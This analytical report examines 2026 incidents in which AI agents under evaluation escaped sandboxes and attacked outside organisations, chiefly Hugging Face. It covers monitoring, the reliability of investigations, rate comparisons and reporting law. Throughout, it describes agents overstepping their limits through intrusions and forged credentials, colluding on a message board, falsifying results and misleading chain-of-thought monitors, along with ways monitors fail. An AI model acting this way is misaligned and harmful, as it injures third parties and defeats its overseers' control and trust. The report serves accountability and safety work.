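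The kind of cheating probably matters more. An agent can look up an answer in one step without discussing it, whereas planning with other agents to falsify records takes many steps and much written reasoning. Chain-of-thought monitoring may therefore be better at catching a long campaign like the one in July than the brief shortcuts that were common in AISI's tests. To catch those shortcuts, a monitor also has to examine the agent's actions.

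### NIST's advice on cheating

In late 2025, before any of the 2026 incidents, Hamin and Edelman published guidance for evaluators on this problem from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models. CAISI had used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. In at least 4.8% of the logs from one internal cyber benchmark, the model had passed by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. For each type of cheating on two other benchmarks, the figure was between 0.1% and 0.3%. These rates count only successful cheating, so they are not comparable with AISI's.

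Hamin and Edelman distinguish "solution contamination", in which a model finds information that gives away the answer, from "grader gaming", in which it exploits a weakness in the scoring. They recommend that evaluators:

- review transcripts, with AI tools to help people cover more of them;
- close loopholes in tasks and state the rules clearly in the prompt;
- agree on what agents may and may not do in each benchmark.

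The guidance is mainly about keeping scores meaningful, and it defines cheating by its effect on the measurement. Although it was not a plan for protecting outsiders from a test, its first recommendation would have helped to do that. A thorough review of the April transcripts could have shown Anthropic three months earlier that its models were online.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and it later removed the package store from its research sandboxes. It is also redesigning the sandboxes on the assumption that agents will sometimes break through a barrier. High-risk code must now run inside a virtual machine, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster. These workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, even through another service, but for some tasks they may use a service that supplies stored copies of web material.

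OpenAI is extending its chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluations, and aims to eventually cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors also examine actions and sequences of activity. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging something, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

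This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when responders confirmed that the behaviour was real but let the test continue. OpenAI is also writing a procedure for model misbehaviour that specifies which teams must take part and who can stop a test. It acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. In August, it was still developing tools to halt a whole class of evaluations and to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page.

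OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans on 8 and 9 July. But OpenAI developed the system after studying this incident, so catching it is a weak test of whether the system would catch a different one. OpenAI also did not publish a false-alarm rate, and staff who receive too many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones.

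OpenAI also had more than an extra day's notice, because its staff knew about the message board two weeks before the break-in. Whether the new system works will depend at least as much on the rule about pausing as on the monitor, and OpenAI has not reported how staff have applied that rule since.

### What Anthropic and AISI changed

Anthropic paused its cyber tests of unreleased models and built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a sandbox and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Because no one has to approve the block, it can prevent harm that happens quickly. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, for example, reached fifteen systems in roughly an hour. Anthropic has not published the share of escape attempts that the classifier catches.

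Organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to follow similar rules. By default, their sandboxes should have no internet access, and the organisations should verify this before each evaluation. They should first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, though ExploitGym shows how hard this can be. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the agent goes beyond the limits of the exercise.

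When Anthropic scanned its recent internal evaluations, it found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. The results are reassuring about the evaluations scanned, but they do not measure how the new classifier would perform against a determined attempt to escape.

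The company has also tried to remove the training tasks that reward cheating. In April, before it knew of the incidents, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks. Some faulty environments still got through because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. OpenAI's staff made a similar error in June, when they decided that an accurate alert did not require them to stop.

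To see what this filtering prevents, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where models could cheat. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face and AISI incidents, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less. The experiment is good evidence that faulty environments can cause such behaviour and that removing them is worthwhile. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the April clean-up, because it used a concentrated set of bad environments rather than the mixture Anthropic would otherwise have trained on.

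AISI now requires a specific justification for giving agents internet access. It is also adding finer network controls, a monitor that can block out-of-scope actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. The network controls should be the most dependable, because they limit what an agent can do even if it writes nothing suspicious and the monitor misses its actions.

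## How far can the published reports be relied on?

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the organisations that ran the tests. They decided which records to search, what to count as an incident and how much to publish. The main outside investigation published so far covers the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI set its limits. The reports are still strong evidence that the intrusions happened, but much weaker evidence of how often models behave this way. The intrusions are well supported because the developers were admitting to serious failures and some of the victims' own records match.

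### Who wrote and checked each report

| Report | Who could cut material | Who else examined the events |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's technical report | OpenAI | CrowdStrike, on key findings |
| METR and Redwood Research's report | OpenAI | OpenAI and Hugging Face, in their own reports |
| Anthropic's reports of July and September | Anthropic | METR, which has not published its findings |
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic, which could also veto it | Nobody, as it reviewed only a document |
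| AISI's incident report | AISI | Anthropic, for the Mythos 5 runs |

OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. It was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing, so it left that subject for later. An explanation of why staff let the test continue on 27 June would belong in that review.

Anthropic carried out its July review with Irregular. The two companies shared responsibility for the faulty set-up, so both had an interest in how the report described it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its feedback changed some wording and details of method but none of their conclusions.

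AISI's incident is unusual because the tester and the developer both analysed the behaviour of Mythos 5 and published their results together in October. AISI had also said in August that it planned to bring in METR for an independent review.

The best corroboration for the Hugging Face attack comes from the company's own logs, which support the order of events in the other accounts. OpenAI's and METR's reports are less independent of each other, because METR used data that OpenAI supplied and OpenAI drew on METR's work for its own analysis. However, METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the two disagree about why the agents attacked.

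### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the outside investigation. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted the computing credits it used for the analysis.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had an interest in the answer, since a flawed benchmark would be partly to blame, but the question was reasonable given how many of the tasks were impossible.

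The agreement left out three topics from METR's earlier list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the extent of the damage, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, so the investigators did not examine the message boards of May or the agents' takeover of OpenAI's research systems on 19 July.

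OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more during the visit. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing data because collecting more would take too long.

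During a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, METR tested how complete its transcripts were. It sampled 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and METR could find the senders of only three of those in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then gathered a larger set of transcripts and invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August. The agents in the final collection of about 1,300 transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps.

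The extra data changed the findings. After the second visit, METR was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. It had also misread "PHASEONE" in the messages as a stage of a joint project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of the group's aims "shifted greatly" during that visit (quoted in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the data, but it could have stopped after the first visit.

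METR was never able to run the internal-only research model or search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to ask OpenAI for the data it wanted. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the machine that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages, because it saw no successful attempt and little reason for them to try, but it could not rule this out.

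### Analysis by a model under investigation

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them and pick out passages for people to check, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", from "slop", slang for low-quality AI output.

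METR found that Sol made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. Some errors went unnoticed for a while, and METR expects that others remain.

Sol's biases are harder to correct for because they may not all skew METR's account in the same direction. Its tendency to accept an agent's view of events could lead METR to understate the deception. But METR also worries that Sol overstated how impressive the agents' cooperation was.

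Sol may even have lied. In the incident, it had worked with other agents on activity it knew to be out of bounds, and METR suggests that reading about such cooperation could have made it more likely to think of colluding. METR noticed no lies but is not confident it would have detected any.

METR defends the method by arguing that it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. It checked Sol's work by hand where it could, but acknowledges that it often had to defer to the model. It is therefore less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate themselves.

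METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. Its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it knew this investigation might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It says that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive claims.

METR's report is more reliable on what the agents did than on the exact share that acted for a particular reason. People could inspect the messages and the quoted chains of thought directly, and Hugging Face's logs confirm the main steps of the break-in. The estimates of what motivated the agents, however, rest on Sol's classifications.

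### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's public report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. For intellectual property reasons, it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. METR's private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, so METR chose the most important and paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed the agents' exact budgets and some information about how it had trained and used the internal-only research model.

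METR stated that, apart from the redactions it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is useful assurance about the questions METR was answering, but readers with other questions still lack important facts. For example, the exact number of agents and their budgets are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how misbehaviour varied with the time an agent had to work.

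OpenAI's report also omits the prompt given to the agents. Forlini pointed this out, and OpenAI did not respond to her question about it. METR described the prompt's main restriction, but the exact wording matters because small changes to instructions had large effects in Anthropic's experiments. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which includes code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI left out the messages between agents that its staff had shown at Black Hat, although it did quote one short note asking for a missing file.

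In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's report contained almost no direct quotations of reasoning from the company's models or employees. METR's report, published the same day, partly fills the gap on the models' reasoning. The gap on employees' reasoning is more serious because METR's scope excluded OpenAI's response. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz added that OpenAI had shown little reflection on its decision-making and safety culture. The published timeline supports this criticism, since it records that staff allowed the test to continue in June but includes little about how they decided this.

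Jackson and Ford gave OpenAI credit for bringing in respected outsiders, but objected that a company with so much at stake had chosen the investigators and decided what they saw. Cotra, one of those investigators, also argued that the public should not have to rely on companies to share such data voluntarily.

### Why the published rates cannot be compared

Anthropic's July review found intrusions in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, but this does not mean that the models in AISI's test were 1,900 times as likely to misbehave in the same situation.

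| | Anthropic's July review | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | Unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems | Unsanctioned actions on the internet, including failed attempts |
| Tasks | Many different cyber tests | One challenge, on two cyber ranges |
| Internet access | Meant to be off, but sometimes available by mistake | On by design |
| Search method | Mainly AI agents searching a very large collection | AI scanning and expert reading of every run |

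The biggest problem is opportunity. An agent can attack an outside organisation only if it can reach one, and most of the agents in the published cases did so after getting stuck. In simplified form:

observed rate = share of runs with an opportunity × rate of misbehaviour in those runs.

Suppose that models misbehaved equally often in both sets of tests whenever they had a comparable opportunity, and that every run at AISI offered one. Anthropic's six cases would then require only about 73 comparable runs:

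6 ÷ (10/122) ≈ 73.

That is about 1 in 1,900 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. Its July report does not give the real number, so differences in opportunity could explain all or only part of the gap. Run length also matters, because a longer run gives an agent more time to get stuck and look elsewhere. The Claude agents in the incidents at Irregular worked for 10 to 34 hours, and many shorter tests would offer little chance of the same behaviour.

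Anthropic's later figures show how much the intrusion rate depends on which records are searched. By September, Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs with intrusions. That is a rate of about 1 in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than in July. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a huge number of records, many from training or from tests that had nothing to do with hacking, and not because the models had become safer.

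The number of incidents found also depends on the search method. In July, for example, Anthropic missed the January incident. For the wider search, Anthropic first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and then had Claude review them. The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked.

But transcripts can mislead the AI reviewers that read them. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read chains of thought, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced them that its environment was simulated. A review that relies on similar AI reviewers could undercount cases in which a model has a persuasive excuse.

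AISI's 8% has a different weakness, because it combines models that behaved very differently. Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, while five models had no cases in their 44 runs. Even that zero is uncertain. If those five models had a true rate of 6.6%, 44 independent runs would still produce no cases about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.066)⁴⁴ ≈ 0.05.

The runs at AISI were not fully independent either, since some agents reused an earlier agent's accounts and files.

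Both figures come from tests in which people told the models to break into something and switched off the classifiers that would normally block such activity. Most users ask for other things and use products with these safeguards on, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but the tests do not show by how much. AISI cautioned that it could not yet estimate how likely the behaviour was in other settings.

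### Which incidents come to light

The published cases are not a random sample of what happened in testing. OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack only after the victim announced an intrusion. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic's search, and Google confirmed its cases after a newspaper asked about them. An agent's use of Tor triggered AISI's alert, so an agent that sent its data over an ordinary connection might have escaped notice.

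An incident is more likely to become public if it causes visible damage, leaves clear records or involves a company that is already looking for such incidents. The disclosed cases are probably more serious than the typical incident, because minor ones attract less attention. They also probably understate the total number. AISI said in August that it was auditing past tests for similar behaviour that it might have missed.

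This bias makes comparisons between developers unreliable, because a company that never searches its records will have no incidents to report. Anthropic's long reports give critics far more material than Meta's short statement does, but this doesn't show that Claude models behave worse than Meta's.

Developers may have no legal duty to report some incidents. Constantin (2026) warned in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the internal-only model that OpenAI blamed for the breach. If they don't, the public will depend on voluntary disclosure for some of the models that developers test with the fewest safeguards.

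### Outside access since August

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the staff's reports but cannot veto them. These terms are clearly better than those of METR's risk-report review. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

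On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give outsiders employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each works on site within an agreed scope. They publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

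Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. The team will also examine whether training encourages such attempts, a topic close to one that METR's investigation had to leave out. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

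NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise. The criticism is fair because an agreed scope can stop an assessor from following evidence into another part of the company.

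*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives another reason why access during development matters. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do such work, but the record supports it. Agents were using a message board during training in May, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack.

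Investigators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. During its visits, METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how OpenAI had assembled the data. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

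The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they were worried that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The public accounts do not establish what information the researchers shared or whether sharing it broke a reasonable rule. Even if it did, other employees may now be more cautious with outside investigators. OpenAI's protocols for its new assessors include a section on discussions with employees, but the value of that section will depend on whether staff believe they can speak freely.

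## How should evaluation incidents be separated from production incidents?

The Hugging Face attack happened during an OpenAI test, but it hit the live production systems that serve Hugging Face's customers. The introduction to OpenAI's technical report states that the agents compromised Hugging Face's production infrastructure and that the test settings did not reflect OpenAI's own production environments. Both statements are true, but a single label conveys only one of them. People may take "evaluation incident" to mean that no outsider was harmed, or "production incident" to mean that ChatGPT broke into a company.

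The two terms still usefully describe where an event began. An evaluation incident begins when a model crosses a boundary set for a test, while a production incident begins with a model serving users under its deployed safeguards. By these definitions, the Hugging Face attack was an evaluation incident that did its worst damage on another company's production systems.

The law firm Lewis Silkin instead separates AI-powered cyber incidents, in which people use AI to improve their attacks, from AI cyber incidents, which the model or agent itself causes. No person directed the attack on Hugging Face, so it was an AI cyber incident. The distinction matters when judging products because developers built many deployed safeguards to stop people from misusing a model.

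### Six facts to record about each case

A useful description of a case covers at least six things:

- what the run was for: training, a test, the developer's own internal use, or a product;
- which deployed safeguards were on;
- whether the model was one that the public could use;
- whether the agent exploited a flaw to get out or used an open path;
- what the model had been told, and what it believed;
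- who was harmed.

Different readers need different information from an incident report. A victim replacing its passwords needs to know what the agent accessed, and an engineer repairing a sandbox needs to know how the agent got out. A customer needs to know whether the model involved is the one on sale and whether the safeguards were on.

Anthropic's July disclosure does not give the date of every run, so the table shows whether a model was commercial or kept for research, but not whether customers had access to it on the day of the run.

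| Case | Purpose | Deployed safeguards | Kind of model | Way out | What it was told or believed | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Test | Off | One research-only, one already public | Exploited flaw | Told to use one assigned flaw; many knew Hugging Face was off limits | Hugging Face, some of its users and other services |
| Claude Opus 4.7 at Irregular | Test | Off | Commercial | Open path | Told it had no internet; recognised a real company | One company and its users |
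| Claude Mythos 5 and the software package | Test | Off | Commercial | Open path | Told it had no internet; decided that everything was simulated | Fifteen systems, and one company's database |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Test | Off | Research-only | Open path | Told it had no internet; stopped when it recognised a real company | One company |
| Gemini at Irregular | Test | Not published | Commercial | Open path | Thought the websites were part of the test | Three companies |
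| Claude Mythos 5 at AISI | Test | Classifiers off | Commercial | Internet access granted | Told which networks to attack; gave poor reasons for thinking other targets were simulated | Software maintainers and a member of the public |
| Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | Test | Not published | Public | Permitted website | Supposed to work without outside help | Nobody |
| OpenAI's model for long tasks | Internal use | Monitoring on | Unreleased | Exploited flaw | Told to post only to Slack | No reported harm |
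| OpenAI agent seeking a protein file | Training | Not published | In training | Permitted web access | Needed a file it could not find | The owner of an exposed login token |

None of these nine cases involves a product that a customer was using. Seven are tests, but the harm in those tests ranges from none to a break-in across several of a company's systems, so the purpose of a run is a poor guide to how serious an incident was.

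The last two rows don't fit either label, "evaluation" or "production." OpenAI's model for long tasks was doing real work for the company, so it was neither being tested nor serving the public. Using only those two labels means misclassifying internal use or leaving it out, which will matter more if developers use their strongest models only internally.

"Safeguards off" is also imprecise. Anthropic's models had kept their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions it sometimes uses in tests. The incidents are therefore evidence about how models with safety training, like those customers use, behave in environments that customers do not normally have.

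Some cases cannot be classified yet. Meta's short statement establishes that its model was in a test, had an unintended connection and exploited a third-party service, but leaves most other facts open. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted in September that Reuters had tied OpenAI to an earlier case, in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Its account does not establish whether those agents were in training, in a test or doing other work, so it is too early to count the case as either an evaluation or a production incident.

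### From test behaviour to products

A test without safeguards is good evidence of what a model can do. OpenAI's agents broke into well-defended systems, and an attacker who obtained a similar model and removed its safeguards could try the same. OpenAI itself warned that attackers will probably use groups of agents deliberately. But such a test is much weaker evidence of what a model will do in a product, where its instructions, tools and limits are different.

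OpenAI has tried to measure that difference with the ExploitGym-based evaluation it built after the incident. The baseline used a short, generic system prompt like those OpenAI gives its research models in tests. In preliminary experiments, using a product's harness and system prompt instead could reduce the tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

This is the best published evidence that the July incident overstates the risk from OpenAI's products. The tasks were still hacking tasks, so more innocent customer requests can't explain the difference. The evidence also shows that a model that attacks outside systems in one setting may rarely do so in another.

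But OpenAI published neither the original rate nor the final one, so the relative drop is hard to interpret. If half of the runs had originally compromised infrastructure, a hundredfold drop would leave 1 in 200 doing so. If the original rate was 5%, it would leave 1 in 2,000.

The number of runs matters too. If researchers see no attacks at all in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as roughly

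3 ÷ n

at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that a rate had fallen from 50% to below 0.5%, OpenAI would need about 600 runs without an attack. To show that it had fallen from 5% to below 0.05%, it would need about 6,000. OpenAI did not say how many it ran.

OpenAI also did not name the model it evaluated. It connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and had shut down the reported workloads of the internal-only model's family by 23 July. Unless OpenAI built and ran the new evaluation within those few days, or later made an exception to the shutdown, the result probably comes from other models, so it may not hold for the one that led the attack.

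The report is also inconsistent about which product supplied the harness. Its alignment section first names ChatGPT and later names Codex, the coding agent. There may have been two experiments, or one description may be a mistake. The product matters because a chat assistant and a coding agent give a model different tools and different opportunities to reach other systems.

The conditions of the July incident may also be hard to reproduce. OpenAI did not report whether its new evaluation included a message board or the very large reasoning budgets that some of the agents had. A system prompt might restrain a single agent that has just started work but have less effect on one that has worked for days and can see hundreds of others ignoring the rules. In Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 much less often when it came three turns earlier, which gives some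 reason to worry about this.

Because OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, the prompt may have caused most of the effect, as the operator's instruction did in Anthropic's replays of Opus 4.7. If so, testers could get much of the benefit by writing better prompts. The result would also be weaker evidence about customers who connect a model to their own software and write their own instructions. OpenAI could find out by testing the product's prompt with the research harness, and the research prompt with the product's harness.

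Even a real hundredfold drop does not guarantee fewer incidents, because the number of incidents also depends on how often people use the model:

expected incidents = rate per run × number of runs.

An incident rate that looks negligible in a test can still matter in a product that many people use. If customers ran 1,000 times as many comparable tasks as testers, a rate 100 times lower than in testing would still produce ten times as many incidents. Few customer sessions are comparable, though, because most customers never give a model an impossible hacking task.

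### The claim that deployed safeguards would have worked

Anthropic made a broader claim in July, writing that the safeguards on its generally available models "would have blocked the behaviors identified". It gave no test results to support this and didn't explain whether the safeguards would have blocked the task at the start, stopped the agent when it reached a real company, or done something else.

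The claim is plausible if it means that a classifier would have refused the task. OpenAI similarly found that the filters its own products use to stop dangerous cybersecurity tasks from reaching its models would have flagged high-risk output from ExploitGym as unsafe. The live test by Wang and colleagues is more convincing. With the filters on, no run of GPT-5.5 got past reconnaissance.

These results show that the filters recognise an openly stated hacking task. But sometimes a user asks for something harmless and the agent hacks something along the way, as happened several times in OpenAI's records. The agent with the exposed login token was looking for a protein file, another took control of a machine to change the time on a social media post, and the model for long tasks was competing in a programming contest. A filter that checks the user's request would be unlikely to stop any of them,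 though a monitor that watches the agent's actions might. OpenAI's retrospective test of auto-review is encouraging, but auto-review was not running when the agents in that test acted.

The agent's reasoning misled the new monitors that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 incident, which is some evidence against the broader version of Anthropic's claim. Anthropic's released models use different safeguards, so the result does not refute the July statement. But a safeguard that relies on another model's judgement can make the same reasoning error as the agent, so Anthropic should replay the incidents with its deployed safeguards on and publish the results.

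Some legitimate users have access that falls between a test and an ordinary product. According to Lewis Silkin, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme after the attack, which lets Hugging Face's teams use OpenAI's models to improve their security. Security teams need a model that will examine and exploit software. If developers relax the filters for them, those teams have a real product without the main safeguard that the ExploitGym results support. An incident involving that product would be a production incident, and tests with every safeguard on would be a poor guide to its likelihood.

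### Evidence from internal and public use

Records of customers' sessions would be the best evidence of how products behave, but the incident reports contain almost none. Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Anthropic's July disclosure describes a released model breaking into an outside organisation while a customer was using it with its safeguards on. Both companies were writing about tests, so the absence of such a case is weak evidence that none has happened.

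More is known about how developers' own staff use models. OpenAI's technical report describes its monitoring of employees' coding agents but doesn't give the number of sessions, alerts or confirmed problems. In a separate sample of OpenAI's Codex use from March 2026, auto-review stopped about 7 in 10,000 actions. A stopped action isn't necessarily misbehaviour, because auto-review may have been too strict or the employee may have wanted the agent to take the action.

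OpenAI's model for long tasks provides the clearest evidence from real work. It broke out of its sandbox even though OpenAI was monitoring it and had not set it a hacking test. This makes it hard to argue that models break out only when testers ask them to attack something and remove the safeguards. The case shows that breakouts can happen in internal use, but not how often, because OpenAI has not published how many tasks the model completed without trouble.

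Developers could answer that question without publishing private conversations. For each model, they could report the number of sessions in which it had tools, the number in which it crossed a boundary, and which safeguards were on. They would also need to report hacking tasks separately from ordinary ones, since the overall rate could be low even if the rate among a small group of security users were high. Outside assessors could check a sample of the records.

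### Two opposite mistakes

The July incident should not be treated as a product failure, because it happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI had given its agents hacking tasks with the filters off, and most of the agents in the attack ran a model that was never meant for release. The attack doesn't show that an ordinary ChatGPT user's session is likely to turn into a break-in.

Treating evaluation incidents as production incidents can also discourage useful testing. If every bad result from a test without safeguards counted against the product, a company could improve its record by testing less or by not searching old transcripts.

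Loose descriptions add to the confusion. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement from the Governor of California, referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped their testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms, but it does not list them. Most of the cases that developers and evaluators have described in detail involved an open or permitted connection, so calling them all escapes draws attention away from the simpler mistakes behind them.

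Dismissing the incident as "only a test" is at least as serious a mistake. Hugging Face had real intruders in its systems, lost private code and had to replace its credentials. For *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry, who leads work on AI and national security at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion intentionally. He replied that people would probably call it a dangerous act of cyber-espionage, and that it would likely violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

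The comparison is limited because OpenAI did not order the attack, and intention matters when deciding what punishment someone deserves. But intention matters much less to the victim. A company that loses control of a dangerous experiment may owe the people it harms compensation and an explanation, even if the harm was unintended.

Outsiders may face more risk from a model before its release than afterwards, unless the developer contains it well, so "only a test" is also a poor reason to treat an incident as less serious. The safeguards that protect people from a released product don't protect outsiders during an evaluation if the developer has switched them off. Hugging Face wasn't taking part in OpenAI's evaluation and had no way of knowing it needed to defend itself.

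### What US state laws count as an incident

Reporting laws show what happens when a definition depends on only one or two of the six facts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It took effect in January 2026. The law has four definitions of such an incident, which apply to the Hugging Face attack as follows:

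| What the law counts | How it applies to the attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | Does not apply, because nobody reported an injury |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The attack was the right kind of event, an unsupervised cyberattack, but the reported damage was nowhere near this scale |
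| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody reported an injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the definition about deception mentions tests, and it excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A death caused by an agent during a test would still be reportable. KQED and Mission Local therefore both overstate this exclusion. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes the reporting rules as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

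Whether the exclusion covers the Hugging Face attack depends on what "this behavior" means. In the law, the phrase refers to a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. OpenAI designed its ExploitGym runs to measure whether agents could exploit assigned flaws in other software, and it did not want them to deceive OpenAI. The exclusion fits Anthropic's April test of Claude Mythos Preview much better, because a simulated user had told that model to try to escape.

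The agents also did things that could reasonably count as deception. They forged administrator credentials to take over OpenAI's package store, and METR found falsified results in at least 96 transcripts. It is less clear whether these actions showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI called the agents' abilities a critical shift in the security landscape, which supports the view that they did. But the law sets a very high threshold for a catastrophe, and most of the falsified results were small experiments.

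California officials decided that no report was necessary. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their main findings about forged credentials and altered records. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Neither statement, as reported, explains how the office interpreted the deception clause. Mission Local also found that the law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases or the hijacked German website.

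SB 53 has separate rules for internal use. Large developers must assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and normally send the state a summary every three months. Cal OES accepts these summaries confidentially through the reporting portal described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But the law does not define internal use, so it is unclear whether the term includes tests. Under the law, giving a model to someone else mainly for evaluation is not deployment. Sending an unreleased model to a company such as Irregular for that purpose therefore does not trigger the public report that developers must publish when they release a model.

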